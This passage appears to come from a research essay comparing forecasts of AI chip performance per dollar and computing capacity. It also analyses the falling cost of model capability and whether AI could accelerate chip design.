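The best-known assumption comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra used comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI, and then estimated when somebody could afford it. She assumed that operations per dollar would double every 2.5 years, a growth rate of 32% a year, and level off at about 10²⁴ late in the century.

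That rate was slightly too low for the years since. It matches the FP32 trends of the time, but dense FP16 has improved faster. The ceiling, however, looks much too high. It is nearly 600,000 times the computation that a dollar spent on an H100 buys over four years. Even if the hardware were free, a dollar of electricity at today's prices would buy only about 4.5 × 10²¹ FP16 operations at the estimated limit of CMOS efficiency and 40% utilization. Switching to 4-bit numbers would raise that 16-fold, but the ceiling would still be 14 times higher, so reaching it would take a different technology or far cheaper power.

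Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), written for the scenario *AI 2027*, covers a much shorter period. It forecasts that the world's AI computing capacity will grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027, with a factor of 1.65 from making more chips and 1.35 from better ones. It needs no ceiling over so few years. The 1.35 refers to performance per unit of silicon, not per dollar. From the H100 to Rubin, speed per square millimeter grew 20% a year in FP16 and 46% in FP8, so 35% is a reasonable middle figure. Total capacity grew about 2.6-fold in the latest year, somewhat faster than Dean expected.

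More recent models mostly extend measured trends. Zheng and colleagues, for example, extrapolate their own FP16 trend. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) projects the output and efficiency of AI chips to 2050 but trusts current trends only until about 2030. TSMC's lead times support that cutoff. Judging by them, nodes for the early 2030s are about the furthest ahead that anyone has started developing.

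| Forecast | Quantity | Growth per year | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Operations per dollar | 32% | about 10²⁴ |
| Dean, 2025 | Speed per unit of silicon | 35% | none, ends in 2027 |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2026 | Dense FP16 speed per dollar | 43% | none stated |
| Measured, 2007–2025 | Dense FP16 speed per nominal dollar | 41% | |
| Measured, 2023–2025, weighted by sales | Speed times bit width, per constant dollar | 49% | |

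Pessimistic forecasts have a worse record than any of these. In a 2023 essay, Constantin considered a scenario in which memory bandwidth kept growing by about 19% a year, as it had for 20 years. Useful computing could then grow only threefold by 2030, an outcome that "looks like getting GPT-5 in 2040." OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. Rubin already has 5.7 times the H100's memory bandwidth, because manufacturers adopted faster, more expensive memory instead of waiting for ordinary memory to improve. Constantin did list better memory among the developments that could change this outcome.

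### How much the rate matters

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, and performance per dollar 1.49-fold. Spending accounts for the rest:

2.5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 1.68.

Buyers are therefore spending about 68% more each year in constant dollars. On a logarithmic scale, better performance per dollar accounts for 44% of the growth and higher spending for 56%. This split is approximate because one of the two rates used to calculate it starts in 2024 and the other in 2023.

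Better hardware accounts for a smaller share of the growth in computing used for the largest training runs. Since 2020, that computing has grown fivefold a year and its cost 3.5-fold. Computing per dollar has therefore grown 1.43-fold a year, which is 22% of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

For different rates of improvement, the table shows how long it would take to sell 1,000 times as much computing per quarter as today. The 12% row uses the rate from TSMC's nodes alone, assuming constant wafer prices.

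| Growth in performance per dollar | Years if spending grows 68% a year | Years if spending stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 7.5 | 17 |
| 41% | 8.0 | 20 |
| 32% | 8.7 | 25 |
| 24% | 9.4 | 32 |
| 12% | 10.9 | 61 |

While spending grows this fast, cutting the rate of hardware improvement from 49% to 24% delays the result by only two years. But spending must rise about 50-fold in the first row of that column and almost 300-fold in the last. Once spending levels off, the same cut delays the result by 15 years. The choice of rate therefore matters most for forecasts that extend past the early 2030s, when the roadmaps end.

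### The falling cost of a given capability

People often cite a much faster decline in the price of getting a given quality of answer from an AI model. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) calculated what it cost to run language models on three benchmarks of science, mathematics and programming questions, by multiplying each model's price between April 2024 and November 2025 by the number of tokens it used. It then fitted the price of running each benchmark against the model's score and the date. For the models that offered the best value, the price of a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year.

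Only a small part of that came from chips. The researchers looked at models whose weights anyone can download, because many companies compete to run these and their prices should therefore stay close to cost. After dividing out Rahman's estimate of the fall in hardware prices, they were left with a factor of about three a year, which they attribute to better algorithms in a broad sense, including better training data and more efficient model designs. The gap between open and closed models gives an estimate of how much falling profit margins contributed.

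If hardware prices fell 30% a year, hardware contributed a factor of 1.43, or between 15% and 22% of the total decline on a logarithmic scale. If Rahman's figure instead means a 30% rise in performance per dollar, the factor is 1.3 and the algorithmic estimate rises by about a tenth, so the ambiguity matters little here. "Algorithms" also includes better software for running models on the same chips.

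The rate of decline also varied widely around the average. On the science benchmark, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Including models that weren't the best value cuts the rate of decline by almost half. But the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year because newer models are larger and write much longer answers.

A forecaster who assumes that the price of computing falls tenfold each year will greatly overstate hardware progress. Another mistake is to count algorithmic progress twice, once in the price and again in a separate term for efficiency.

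### Could AI speed up chip design?

All of these projections assume that people keep improving chips at about the usual pace. But AI systems could come to do much of the work of chip designers and process engineers. Better chips would then arrive sooner, computing would get cheaper, and the extra computing would be used to run more AI systems that do research.

AI already designs parts of chips. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google trained a system to arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that can take engineers months. Google has used it for several generations of TPU. Outside researchers who tried to reproduce the method found that older techniques often did as well or better, and Google replied that these researchers hadn't trained the system properly. Nvidia used a similar approach to design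 adders up to 25% smaller than those from standard tools at the same speed, and the H100 has nearly 13,000 circuits designed that way. In 2025 Google's AlphaEvolve, a coding agent based on language models, found unnecessary bits to remove from an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming TPU.

These savings are real, but they are in small parts of a chip and don't yet show up in measures of the whole chip. Nvidia's FP16 speed per transistor, for example, hasn't risen since the H100. Today's AI systems are much more capable than the ones that produced these savings, but most chips designed with their help haven't reached customers.

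The usual objection to the idea that AI could speed up chip improvement is that factories take too long. Wei said of the five to seven years a new node takes, "There are no shortcuts." An AI system that began to improve process technology today would first affect chips made in about 2032. Testing a change means sending wafers through a fab, which takes months no matter how quickly the change was designed. New capacity also requires buildings and machines.

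This reply is strong for new nodes but weaker for chip design. A new chip on an existing node needs no new factory, and design alone can improve performance substantially. FP8 speed per transistor more than doubled from Blackwell to Rubin, a larger gain than TSMC promises from N3E to A14. Faster design could therefore improve chips within two or three years, but only until designers run out of better ways to arrange the same transistors.

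Economists have a different objection. Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s, so the doublings continued only because companies kept hiring more researchers.

But the same numbers also support the idea that AI could help. There were about 21 doublings in those 43 years, so each was only about 15% harder than the last (18^(1/21) ≈ 1.15). If AI multiplied research effort tenfold, progress would at first be ten times as fast, and growing difficulty would slow it to the old pace only after about 17 more doublings (1.15¹⁷ ≈ 10). Current chips are only seven or eight doublings from the estimated limit of CMOS efficiency.

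The calculation assumes that the past relationship still holds close to physical limits, which is doubtful. It also assumes that AI can multiply all research effort, but much of chipmakers' research spending goes to equipment and test wafers. Still, it suggests that fabs and physics are more likely than a shortage of ideas to limit progress. TSMC has already chosen the transistors for chips made before about 2030.
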